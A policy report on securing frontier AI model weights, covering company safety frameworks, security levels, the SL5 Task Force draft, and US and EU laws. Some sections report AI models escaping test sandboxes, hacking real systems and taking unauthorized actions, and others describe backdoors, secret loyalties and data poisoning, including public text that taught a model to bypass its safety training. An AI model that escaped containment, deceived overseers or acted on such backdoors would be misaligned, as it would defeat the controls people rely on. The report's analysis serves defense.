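GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Version 3, released on February 24, 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) argued that the safeguards for more capable models might be impossible without collective action, and cited RAND's view that SL5 wasn't yet achievable. The policy adds that if only careful developers paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

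Anthropic plans to maintain ASL-3 or better unilaterally. It also promises to research unconventional defenses against the best-resourced attackers and to keep central logs of all critical development work, which AI would search for suspicious behavior by employees and models. It had started the research projects by April. The company publishes detailed goals in a roadmap and grades its own progress, but doesn't treat the goals as hard commitments.

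Anthropic's recommendations for the industry are much stricter. For models that could automate AI research, Anthropic thinks a developer should be able to argue convincingly that theft of the weights, even by a top-tier state, wouldn't make catastrophe significantly more likely. It expects this to require roughly SL4, which seems too low, since RAND designed SL4 to stop only the standard operations of such states. The recommendations also cover malicious insiders, including the chief executive. Anthropic therefore now recommends protection against people it excluded from ASL-3, but hasn't promised to provide it unilaterally.

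Anthropic still commits to delaying a highly capable model in some cases. If there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, it will wait until it has a strong safety argument. It will also delay if all the relevant competitors have strong safeguards and its own are worse. Anthropic itself decides whether these conditions hold. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, objects that version 3 abandons unilateral commitments to slow down or stop.

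Anthropic's old promise was weaker than it sounded, because the company had reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a rival went ahead without them. But outsiders could judge fairly clearly whether the company had broken it, and that is harder under version 3.

Anthropic has revised the policy four times since. Version 3.1 clarifies that the company may pause in other circumstances too, and version 3.2 lets the trust that helps oversee the company request outside reviews of its risk reports. Version 3.4 guarantees the complete reports to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance. This protects sensitive details, but fewer people can notice if a published report leaves out something important.

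### How the frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues at the research organization SaferAI scored the twelve frameworks in December 2025 on 65 weighted criteria they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework got 0 percent on a criterion it didn't mention and up to 100 percent for an exemplary commitment. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

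Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34 percent, followed by OpenAI at 33. Meta scored 21 percent, Google DeepMind 20 and xAI 16, and the median was 18. A company that matched the best commitment on each criterion would have scored 54 percent, so most developers could improve a lot by adopting their rivals' commitments.

The study gave companies separate security scores for how clearly they defined the protection their models need and how well they described the measures that would provide it. Meta scored 75 percent on the definition but only 10 percent on the measures, while OpenAI scored 10 percent on the definition and 40 percent on the measures. Anthropic also scored 40 percent on measures, and xAI scored zero. Amazon had the highest score for measures, 74 percent, largely because it devoted nearly three pages to its security infrastructure and named specific encryption standards.

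The scores for evidence were lower. Amazon got 50 percent for showing that its measures would meet its own thresholds, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got 25. Only Anthropic and OpenAI described a substantial process for having outsiders verify this, and each scored 25 percent for it.

These scores measure what companies have written down, not how secure they are, so a developer with excellent security but a short framework would score badly. A developer could also score well despite breaking its promises. xAI, for example, broke one when it released Grok 4 without the documentation its framework had promised. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, which scored highest on defining the required protection. The study assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, not version 3.

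Companies can legitimately keep some security measures secret, because a detailed description could help an attacker. But this doesn't excuse a low score on the definition, since OpenAI could say which attackers it aims to stop without revealing how.

### Estimates of actual security

In her May 30 talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving solidly into SL3. She thought the most advanced might have begun on SL4, while some were well below the rest. Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people from across the industry. She stressed that no public source gives the companies' levels. She also said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' laptops, which RAND rules out at SL2 and above.

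A year later, *Closing the AI Security Gap* put frontier developers broadly at SL3. It found some measures closer to SL4, mostly at Anthropic, such as allowing only approved software to run and limiting the bandwidth of outgoing traffic. Anthropic enforced the bandwidth limit in the network, whereas RAND's SL4 requires hardware enforcement. The Financial Times report mentioned earlier placed OpenAI and Anthropic at SL3 or below.

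These estimates agree fairly well and suggest modest progress since early 2025. But they may rely on some of the same people, and none cites a published audit. It is also unclear whether they refer to the measures a company has installed or the attackers it could stop. SL3 is probably the best guess for the leading companies, but there is a real chance that some are lower.

### Leaks and unauthorized access in 2026

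Anthropic had several security failures in the spring, which *Closing the AI Security Gap* treats as signs of a low security baseline. In March, a misconfigured publishing system exposed information about its unreleased Mythos Preview model. Later that month, the company accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. Both leaks resulted from ordinary mistakes and didn't require a skilled attacker. They show that secrets can leak from systems outside the training cluster.

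In April, unauthorized users reached Mythos Preview through a contractor's access on the day Anthropic began offering the model to a limited group. Anthropic could cut off this access, whereas it could not disable a stolen copy of the weights, but the incident shows that restricting a model to trusted partners works only if the partners control who uses their access.

### AI agents that left their test environments

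Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies were found over the summer to have escaped internal test environments, and that some hacked real systems. In these cases, the threat came from inside the system. Developers often test models' hacking skills in a sandbox, an environment meant to be isolated from other systems.

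Anthropic disclosed three incidents on July 30 in which Claude models had reached the internet and other systems during security tests. CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents* reports that the company blamed a misconfiguration in an outside tester's environment. The sandbox could contain the models only if it was set up correctly, and Anthropic relied on another company to do that. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* identifies the security firm Irregular as the outside tester in incidents involving Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. A weakness at one tester can therefore affect several developers.

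OpenAI had earlier disclosed similar behavior by its own models and has published an independent review of its incident by METR, a research group that tests AI models. At the end of August, Anthropic was still planning to work with METR on a review of its own incidents, ITPro reports.

The UK's AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorized actions during a test. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so no barrier failed. The incident shows that developers can't rely on a model to follow its instructions once it has a connection, so someone has to monitor and limit what it does.

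In a letter to Congress, Anthropic attributed its incidents to the misconfiguration rather than to the models' goals. It later walked the letter back, and by August 31 it was also citing "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. In its August risk report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that models tamper with an organization's systems or decisions from "very low" to "low", according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026).

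These reports matter for weight security because an agent that can escape a sandbox might be able to take data with it, although none of them describes the theft of a frontier model's weights. They also suggest that developers should treat their own models as possible insider threats.

### What Anthropic changed afterward

Anthropic paused its outside security tests for several weeks. When it resumed them, it had a system that detects escape attempts by a model, blocks the action before it runs and alerts a person. It also began blocking outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default and reducing how many human and automated accounts can reach the weights. Both measures would also hinder a human thief. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security work.

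On November 30, Anthropic announced that it had delayed the start of training for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, partly to improve the security of its weights. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that it has set up highly restricted clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were or how many remain. (Anthropic separately held back the general release of some finished models until it could better detect misuse.)

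Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original training date or can check when the work is good enough. It concedes that Anthropic had already disclosed the delay in its October share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. So the delay is probably real, but it doesn't show how well the new clusters would withstand an attack. Anthropic has also given evaluators from METR and two other organizations access to its models similar to that of employees, which could produce better evidence if their evaluations cover the security of the weights.

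## Security standards written for AI

Outside evaluators with access to a developer's systems still need an agreed standard to judge its security against. Several organizations have been writing such standards since 2025. Most are unfinished, and all are voluntary. Only the SL5 Task Force has drafted one meant to stop a leading state's top-priority operations.

### How drafters make an overlay

Most of the American projects adapt NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* describes overlays as "fully-specified sets of cybersecurity controls", so drafters have to fill in the values the catalogue leaves open.

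The control against exfiltration shows how this works. NIST numbers it SC-7(10): SC is the family on system and communications protection, 7 is the control on network boundaries, and 10 is an optional addition to that control. It tells an organization to prevent exfiltration and to test for it as often as the organization decides. Drafters of an overlay for training clusters might proceed as follows:

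1. They pick a starting baseline, say NIST's high one, and find that it leaves out SC-7(10).
2. They select the control from the catalogue and add it.
3. They fill in the blank, for example with "every 90 days and after any change to the network boundary".
4. They write guidance for this use. A tester might put a dummy file as large as the weights on the cluster and try to get it out unnoticed.
5. They adjust controls that pull the other way, such as backup rules that multiply copies of the weights.
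6. They record a reason for each change, so that an assessor can tell a deliberate omission from an oversight.

If the catalogue has nothing suitable, the drafters write a new control. The finished overlay contains only the differences from the baseline, so it is short but can't be used on its own.

### NIST's overlays and its Cyber AI Profile

NIST began its overlay project in August 2025 with a concept paper, under the name Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS). According to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, the agency renamed the project on October 20, 2026, because an executive order of September 29 directs agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The project itself hasn't changed and still covers ordinary chatbots.

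NIST proposes five overlays. Four are for organizations that use or adapt AI, with one each for generative models (such as chatbots), predictive models, single AI agents and groups of agents. The fifth, for AI developers, matters most for frontier weights. NIST plans to build it by mapping SP 800-53 controls to two of its other documents, one on secure software development for generative AI and a draft on managing the risk of misuse. The misuse draft includes an objective on model theft, so the developer overlay should at least mention it.

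By late October 2026, NIST had published very little of this. Its project page offered only the concept paper and an annotated outline from January, which NIST (2026) wrote to prepare the overlay for predictive AI. That category includes software that scores loan applications, which is very different from training a frontier model. NIST lists model weights among the components it wants to protect, but it hasn't said which attackers the developer overlay should stop, and its ordinary baselines don't address states or insiders. NIST also says organizations may use as many or as few of its suggestions as they like.

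The Cyber AI Profile applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework to AI. NIST released a preliminary draft in December 2025. The profile aims to help organizations secure AI systems, use AI for defense, and resist attacks that use AI. Preventing weight theft falls under the first aim. Like the framework, the profile sets no minimum that an inspector could hold a company to.

NIST's draft on AI data centers, by Guo and Tomlinson, analyzes threats and gaps and should lead to guidelines later. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* explains that the draft responds to a call for such standards in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. The draft divides responsibility among the data center's operator, its tenants and the model's owner, but most of the measures it discusses fall to the operator. If weights are stolen from a rented data center, the developer and the operator could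 each blame the other unless a later text assigns each control to one of them.

### Other standards for AI

The Cloud Security Alliance has finished its AI Controls Matrix, the list of 243 controls mentioned earlier. The matrix lists model theft as a threat but doesn't rank attackers by capability. It covers every kind of AI service, so a company that sells a customer service chatbot uses the same list as a frontier developer.

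ETSI, a European telecommunications and computing standards body, has published TS 104 033, a specification for the platforms that run AI. Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* (2026) reports that the specification forbids remote access to root accounts, which control an entire machine. It also covers protecting models during storage, transfer and processing, and separating customers who share accelerators. One of its techniques, hardware-bound decryption, helps against theft because a stolen file would be unreadable on any other machine. Help Net Security doesn't mention any particular attacker that the requirements should stop.

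CEN and CENELEC, which write standards for the EU's single market, are drafting a cybersecurity standard to support the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as hiring software or AI in medical devices. The main concerns for these systems are poisoned data and hostile inputs, so the standard will probably do little to protect a frontier developer's model weights.

In August, RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) turned SL3 into 262 controls adapted from SP 800-53. The controls address 31 attack vectors that RAND considers highly feasible, but they aren't meant to stop states. RAND thinks a developer could phase them in within six to 12 months. If the leading developers are already near SL3, this is the text they could adopt soonest, and it would give an outside assessor specific controls to check.

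| Text | Status in late 2026 | Weight theft | State attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's overlay for AI developers | Planned | Weights named as a component to protect | Undecided |
| NIST's Cyber AI Profile | Preliminary draft from December 2025 | Falls under securing AI systems | No particular grade |
| NIST's AI data center analysis | Public draft from July 2026 | Covered | Discussed, but no level to meet |
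| AI Controls Matrix | Published | Listed as a threat | No particular grade |
| ETSI TS 104 033 | Published | Covered in storage, transfer and processing | No particular grade |
| CEN-CENELEC cybersecurity standard | In preparation | Minor | No particular grade |
| RAND's SL3 controls | Published as a proposal | Main subject | Excluded |
| SL5 Task Force's draft | Version 0.1 | Main subject | Top-priority operations |

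### The SL5 Task Force's draft

Version 0.1 of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is dated March 2026 and appeared on arXiv in May. Since an update in June, the standard has had 43 controls in 10 of NIST's control families. The Task Force has grown to about 100 technical participants from frontier developers, government and data center companies, plus a group of executives. It thanks OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer and a former cybersecurity director of the National Security Agency for their contributions, but notes that they don't necessarily endorse the text.

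The Task Force wants developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. It doesn't ask anyone to operate at SL5 today. The Institute for Security and Technology, the nonprofit that houses the group, gives a range of three to six months in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. Putting up a shielded building or designing a new chip takes longer than that, so Version 0.1 covers only work that has to begin years ahead, mainly on facilities, hardware and staff. According to MATS, a research training program in AI safety, the Task Force is also building mock SL5 data centers with frontier developers.

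The draft assumes an attacker at RAND's OC5 level. It is meant mainly for a developer close to fully automating AI research, whose best model may be worth more used internally than sold to customers. Besides the weights of "covered models", the Task Force wants to protect research that would help a rival build similar models, inputs an attacker could poison, and outputs an attacker could use for distillation.

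It also counts misaligned AI models, which might sabotage research or copy themselves to outside systems, as insider threats. It leaves specific measures against them to a later version, on the grounds that defenses against states would largely work against them too. Postponing those measures was reasonable in March but looks less so after the summer's sandbox escapes.

### The network and the Weight Enclaves

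The developer would train its covered models and use them internally on a network with no outside connections, the SL5 Network. Machines that read the weights to train, run or fine-tune the model, or to study its inner workings, would sit in separate zones of this network called Weight Enclaves. They would be allowed to run only software that the developer has tested, approved and cryptographically signed, and nobody would be allowed to write and run code on them interactively. Researchers could still try out new code quickly on the rest of the network. Experiments that the model itself designs would also run there, in confined environments.

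Each enclave must fit inside one facility, and no network may connect two enclaves directly. Any transfer that exceeds an enclave's limit on outgoing data must travel on encrypted drives. This is a serious problem for developers who train one model across several sites. If a training step takes ten seconds, accelerators normally combine their results 8,640 times a day, but a daily courier would let them do so only once. The Task Force admits that such training may be infeasible under its rule and asks for evidence on whether long-distance links could be secure enough, even with several encryption devices in a row.

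The limit on outgoing data is the last line of defense because it works even if nobody notices the thief. The Task Force wants hardware to enforce the limit but hasn't set a figure. Each developer would calculate its own from the size of its model and the minimum time it wants a thief to need to copy the whole model. For a one-terabyte model, a ten-year minimum limits outgoing traffic to about 3 kilobytes a second, and a 90-day minimum limits it to about 129. If a thief needs only a tenth of the file, as RAND advises developers to assume, the 90-day limit would let a useful copy out in nine days.

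A strict limit may also conflict with automated research. If 10,000 copies of a model each write 50 tokens a second, they produce about 2 megabytes of text a second, or a terabyte in under six days. The Task Force suggests sending less by dropping the model's intermediate reasoning, combining results inside the enclave, or sending out general plans for less capable models to carry out. It cites no test of whether these measures would be enough, and it says a developer needs other controls if its outputs aren't much smaller than its weights.

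The public can't reach any machine on the SL5 Network, so a developer can't use it to sell access to a covered model. RAND's proposed sites for running finished models would use one-way links called data diodes and critical parts with mathematically proven behavior. The two designs cover internal research and some government work, but neither suits a public chatbot with millions of users.

### Buildings, chips and staff

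All equipment on the SL5 Network, and everywhere people use the network, must be inside a Red Zone, a hardened area based on Intelligence Community Directive 705. Areas with no network path to the protected information are Black Zones. The walls, floor and ceiling of a Red Zone form an unbroken barrier against sound and radio signals. Windows are allowed only where safety codes require them, and every entrance has a vestibule with interlocking doors. Guards must respond to an alarm within five minutes if protected material is in the open, or within 15 minutes if it is in approved containers.

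Racks that process covered models need 100 decibels of shielding, which cuts the power of escaping signals by a factor of ten billion. One reason for such strong shielding is that an advanced model might send messages out by varying its hardware's emissions.

The accelerators have to protect data even if the server around them is compromised. Data arrives encrypted, and the chip decrypts it internally, then encrypts the results before passing them to the server. Before receiving sensitive data, the chip also proves cryptographically which device it is and which firmware it runs, a process called attestation. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips fall short of these requirements, according to the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, because their memory isolation depends on a protected area in the server's main processor. Chip makers' threat models also exclude physical attacks.

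Another weakness of existing designs is that an attacker who controls the server might combine permitted operations into a sequence that leaks data. A chip's firmware could check the order of operations, as it does in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design. Alternatively, a developer could merge small operations into larger blocks and verify in advance that no combination of the blocks leaks data. This would not require the chip maker's cooperation, but it could make the developer's own software more complicated. Most of the other features do require the chip maker's cooperation, and buyers have to ask for them before the design goes to the factory.

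The Task Force defines five sensitivity levels for staff (SenL-1 to SenL-5), and the company assigns one to every position. All employees fill in a private version of the form that the US government uses for security clearances. The company rescreens them every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5. At SenL-3, employees must report foreign contacts and follow restrictions on second jobs. SenL-4 also requires notice of travel, and SenL-5, the level for people who look after the weights, adds restrictions that apply after they leave the company.

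Under the March text, only SenL-5 staff may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and even they must be with a second authorized person. Read literally, this means an ordinary researcher would need either SenL-5 clearance or a SenL-5 escort all day, because everyone who uses the SL5 Network must do so from a Red Zone. The June wording in the SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening* focuses on people with unescorted access to Weight Enclaves, so the Task Force may intend a narrower rule.

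The June text also offers two ways to vet people at the highest levels. A developer could use its own screening under the SenL system or enter a formal partnership in which the government investigates and decides. The Task Force believes the partnership would provide the strongest assurance but might need new legal authority. According to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, a June 2026 presidential memorandum told the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies, and it listed help with vetting as one possible form of support.

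### What an inspector could test now

The Task Force wrote a planning document, but a legislator drafting a statute might well copy it, because no other draft standard addresses state attackers so directly. The quotations below are NIST's wording, and the third column shows what the Task Force adds.

| Control | NIST's wording | The Task Force's addition | Testable now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PE-3(8) | "Employ access control vestibules at" places the organization defines | "All Red Zone entry and exit points" | Yes |
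| SC-15(3) | "Disable or remove collaborative computing devices and applications" from defined areas | All systems and devices in Red Zones | Yes |
| AC-3(2) | "Enforce dual authorization for" actions the organization defines | Emphasis on covered models and their keys, but no fixed list | Only against the company's own list |
| SC-7(10) | "Prevent the exfiltration of information" and test for it at a frequency the organization defines | A hardware limit on outgoing data, with no figure and no test frequency | Only against the company's own figures |
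| SR-9 | "Implement a tamper protection program for the system, system component, or system service" | Protection wherever a chip holds unencrypted data | Not fully, because current chips fall short |

About 11 of the 43 controls resemble the first two rows and cover buildings, shielding, network separation, approved software and encryption devices. An inspector with the right training could check them today, since intelligence agencies and their contractors already use most of the necessary products. For example, the inspector can read the labels on the two encryption devices between Larkfield's facilities to confirm that different companies made them, then look up whether each has the required federal validation. Checking that the network has no outside connections is harder, because a single forgotten cable breaks the rule.

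Nine controls describe features of the accelerator. Commercial chips already have some of these, such as firmware checks at startup, but memory isolation that the chip itself controls and protection against physical attack don't yet exist in the form the Task Force wants. A statute that required all nine immediately would therefore ban the activity it was meant to secure. Two related controls, on purchase contracts and on testing a sample of chips before accepting them, are enforceable now but can only confirm which features the chips have.

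Five controls deal with poisoned data and other hostile content. An inspector can verify that the company holds outside data in a physically separate staging area until it has been screened, but that doesn't show the screening works. The Task Force calls reliable detection an open research problem and concedes that the best available methods aren't good enough against sophisticated attackers.

The Task Force's additions to another ten controls, which cover suppliers, mostly refer the reader to NIST's SP 800-161, a guide to supply-chain risk. Several include qualifications such as "where feasible". An inspector could check whether Larkfield keeps a list of its suppliers, but would struggle to prove that Larkfield should have found a second maker of accelerators.

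Inspectors can use paperwork to check the four controls on staff, by counting completed forms and overdue screenings. They can't tell whether a private company without access to intelligence files would have caught a foreign agent, and the Task Force doubts that it would.

If the draft became law, its most serious weakness would be its scope. The developer decides which models are covered, so Larkfield could escape every control by declaring that its newest model doesn't qualify. The developer also chooses which parts of Directive 705 to apply, depending on whether it wants to prevent only theft of weights and keys or also sabotage and theft of algorithmic secrets. Its own security chief accredits the building. The Task Force lists self-certification among its open questions, but a legislator would need to settle all three points before copying any of the draft.

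The references also need work. The Task Force cites the 2014 edition of CNSSI 1253, although a newer edition came out in 2022, and it links to copies of two specifications on emanations hosted on unofficial websites. A law would have to name current editions that companies can obtain from an official source.

Version 0.1 also deliberately omits NIST's control families on audit logs, incident response and storage media, even though the Task Force expects developers to carry weights between buildings on drives. The Task Force plans to take most of the missing controls from the Defense Department's Impact Level 6, and the separate *SL5 Control Catalog* has begun that work. A developer that met all 43 controls today would therefore have some very strong defenses but might still lack ordinary ones.

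The Task Force was probably right to begin with the items that take a long time to implement, since a developer can rewrite its logging rules in weeks but can't add shielding to a chip it has already bought. Some of the missing technology may also be too expensive or too far off for one company to develop, so Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national program.

### Levels for tampering and hidden loyalties

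An attacker might want to change a model rather than steal it. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) points out that RAND's security levels concern secrecy and that nobody has defined equivalent levels for integrity, which means keeping a model free of secret or unauthorized changes. The paper recommends that NIST write voluntary frameworks to protect AI systems throughout their development and use.

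Banerjee and Aarne distinguish sabotage, which makes a model worse at its work, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. Sabotage is fairly easy to notice because the model's test scores fall. Subversion can be as crude as a political slant. A more dangerous kind is a backdoor, where the model behaves normally until it sees a trigger phrase and then, for example, writes insecure code. The worst case is a secret loyalty, where the model works toward the attacker's goals in any situation, without a trigger. Banerjee and Aarne don't think current models are capable of this, but expect that models may be before long.

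An attacker may be able to compromise a model without breaking in, by putting malicious text in public data that the model is trained on. A security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put such text in public code repositories, and DeepSeek's R1 model learned from it how to bypass its safety training. In experiments that Banerjee and Aarne cite, 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of very different sizes, up to 13 billion parameters. If an inspector read 10,000 random documents from a training set of a billion, the chance of finding even one of those 250 would be about a quarter of a percent.

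Limits on outgoing data don't stop this attack, because the attacker only needs to get a small amount of harmful material in. A developer could protect its weights at SL5 even though an attacker has already altered the model to serve their own purposes. Many other safeguards help against both theft and tampering, including access controls, logs that nobody can alter, and insider threat programs. But protecting a model's integrity also requires records of where training data came from, tests of the finished model, and monitoring of its behavior in use.

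An integrity scale could borrow RAND's five grades of attacker, with each level meant to stop the matching grade from changing a model unnoticed. It would be hard to show that a developer had reached a given level. Stealing weights involves a transfer that defenders can look for, but a good backdoor looks like any other part of the model. Banerjee and Aarne recommend exercises in which security companies try to poison frontier models, which could provide some evidence. If a developer's auditors found 18 of 20 planted backdoors, a regulator would know that they usually catch the kinds the testers thought of, but not whether they would catch a different kind, which a foreign intelligence service would presumably try to use.

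## What current law requires

California, New York, Illinois and the EU have laws that deal with the security of frontier models. None names RAND's levels or the SL5 draft as a minimum.

A law can require a developer to describe its security, to follow its own description, or to reach a set level of protection. Suppose Larkfield, the fictional developer, only has to describe its security. It complies by publishing an accurate account, even if the account shows that any engineer can copy the weights. If it also has to follow its description, and has written that two people approve every copy, it breaks the law when one engineer makes a copy alone. If it has to reach a set level of protection, it can break the law even when two people approve every copy, because that may not be enough to stop the attackers that level is meant to stop. The state laws require developers to describe their security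 and to follow their descriptions. The EU requires a level of protection but defines it vaguely.

### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA, a database of AI laws). A large frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, including its affiliates' revenue. Only large developers have to publish a safety framework, so a startup with billions in funding but little revenue can train a frontier model without disclosing how it protects the weights.

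SB 53 requires the framework to describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects, including its cybersecurity practices for securing "unreleased model weights" against unauthorized modification or transfer "by internal or external parties". The law doesn't specify how capable an attacker these practices should be able to stop. The developer must also describe how it approaches incorporating national and international standards and industry best practices, but the law doesn't name any or clearly require the developer to adopt one.

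The developer then has to follow its framework. It can change the framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 standard to exclude more insiders from the threats it covers, and gave its reasons in a changelog. SB 53 would probably allow the same change.

Requiring developers to follow their own frameworks gives them a reason to promise little. Larkfield's sentence about two approvers is precise enough for a prosecutor to prove a violation. If a rival promises only "appropriate access controls", almost nothing it does will clearly break that promise. SB 53 counters this to some extent by forbidding materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about compliance with the framework, and by protecting certain employees who report violations. Publication also lets customers and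 journalists compare developers' promises, but weak promises remain legal.

Developers may redact their frameworks to protect trade secrets or their own cybersecurity. They must describe what they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years, but SB 53 doesn't require them to send it to the state. Only the attorney general can sue over violations, with penalties of up to $1 million each. A developer wouldn't buy the $50 million safeguard in the earlier example just to avoid a fine of that size, but it might do so to avoid the bad publicity.

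### Which weights the state laws cover

SB 53 doesn't define "unreleased". The sensible reading is that weights are unreleased until the developer publishes them, which would cover a model that customers can use only through the company's service. A developer could argue that selling access to a model counts as releasing it, but a court would probably reject that reading because it would exclude most of the weights a thief would want today.

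SB 53 may also fail to cover some checkpoints. It defines a model weight as a parameter in a frontier model, and a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations. If a training run will use 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations, a checkpoint saved 90 percent of the way through was trained with only 0.99 × 10²⁶, so SB 53, read literally, doesn't cover this nearly finished model. A court might reject that reading too, since the company counts as a frontier developer from the start of the run.

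Algorithmic secrets are clearly outside the weights clause. SB 53 mentions trade secrets only to say that a developer may withhold them from the public and that a state official should consider them before sharing a report. It doesn't require developers to protect them from theft. New York and Illinois use almost the same definitions and the same clause on weights, so all three states have these gaps.

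### What New York's amendment removed

New York first passed a stricter law. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) (the RAISE Act) required a large developer to write and implement a safety and security protocol before deploying a frontier model. The protocol had to describe "reasonable administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections" that would appropriately reduce the risk of unauthorized access leading to critical harm, "including by sophisticated actors". The developer also needed appropriate safeguards against an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

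A court could therefore have found Larkfield's security inadequate even if Larkfield had described it accurately and followed the description. The most natural reading of "sophisticated actors" would also include foreign intelligence services. The first version came closer than any other state text discussed here to requiring a level of protection against nation-states. It defined large developers as those that had spent more than $100 million on computing for training, so it would have covered the startup with few customers. Fines went up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

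New York's original RAISE Act was in force for only about a week. The governor signed it on December 19, 2025, after negotiating an amendment with lawmakers, and signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. By its own terms, the original had taken effect on March 19, 90 days after it became law. The amendment, as introduced by the New York State Senate (2026), repeals the original and replaces it with a law similar to SB 53. The codified version, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), takes effect on January 1, 2027.

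New York requires a large developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, whereas California requires a description of how the developer approaches it. Two general sentences on weight security that might be enough in California would probably not be enough in New York. New York's fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

New York also creates an office in its Department of Financial Services that can write rules to implement the act, including additional reporting and publication requirements. The office could probably ask developers for more information about how they protect their weights. It probably could not set a minimum level of security, because the act contains no such requirement to implement.

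Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) praised the RAISE Act for requiring reasonable cybersecurity protections and safeguards. The version the legislature passed did require them, but the amendment dropped the requirement. The amendment spares developers from guessing what a court would consider reasonable and lets them use much the same framework in both states, but it also leaves them free to decide how much security they need.

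### Illinois and the reach of state law

The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)*. The engrossed bill, which predates the signing, repeats California's clause on model weights almost word for word. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a summary of the signed act by the law firm Morrison Foerster, lists the same duty.

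The Illinois General Assembly's engrossed bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, would not require large developers to publish and follow a framework until January 1, 2028. During 2027, they would have to register with the state, but the framework duty would not yet require them to describe their security. From 2028, they would also need a yearly independent audit, which neither California nor New York requires. The fines would be the same as in New York.

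Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* interprets these laws as covering any frontier developer whose models are accessible to users in the three states, which would include nearly every major developer in the world. It also reports that only a handful of models exceed the computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations today, but that analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. The revenue threshold will therefore become more important as more small companies become able to train models above the computing threshold.

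### When a developer has to report a theft

California, New York and Illinois require frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in the other two. Theft of weights counts as one only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If a foreign intelligence service copies a model and uses it for espionage without injuring anyone, the developer doesn't have to report the theft under this clause. If someone is injured later, the developer may never learn that the stolen copy played a part.

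The states' reporting rules are stricter about deception by a model than about theft of weights by a person. Developers must report a model that deceives them to get around their controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, even if nobody is hurt. This doesn't apply to behavior in a test designed to provoke it. So a model that tricked its developer to copy its own weights might trigger a report, while an employee who sold the same weights would not.

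New York's original act required developers to report any theft, inadvertent release or escape of model weights within 72 hours if it provided demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The amendment dropped this requirement, which may harm weight security more than any of its other changes. Governments can't judge how common thefts are if companies may keep them secret, and companies can report a theft without anyone having to decide what level of security is adequate.

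The EU is stricter on this point. Developers that have signed its Code of Practice must report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. They must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including exfiltration of the weights, within five days.

### The EU's duty to provide adequate protection

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. This requirement has applied since August 2, 2025, but providers have until August 2027 to comply for models they put on the market before it took effect.

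The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. This threshold is a tenth of the American one, and the Act sets no minimum revenue for developers. The independent experts who led the drafting of the Code's security chapter assumed that only five to 15 providers would have these duties. They warned that hundreds of models might exceed the threshold within a few years and asked the Commission to update the threshold.

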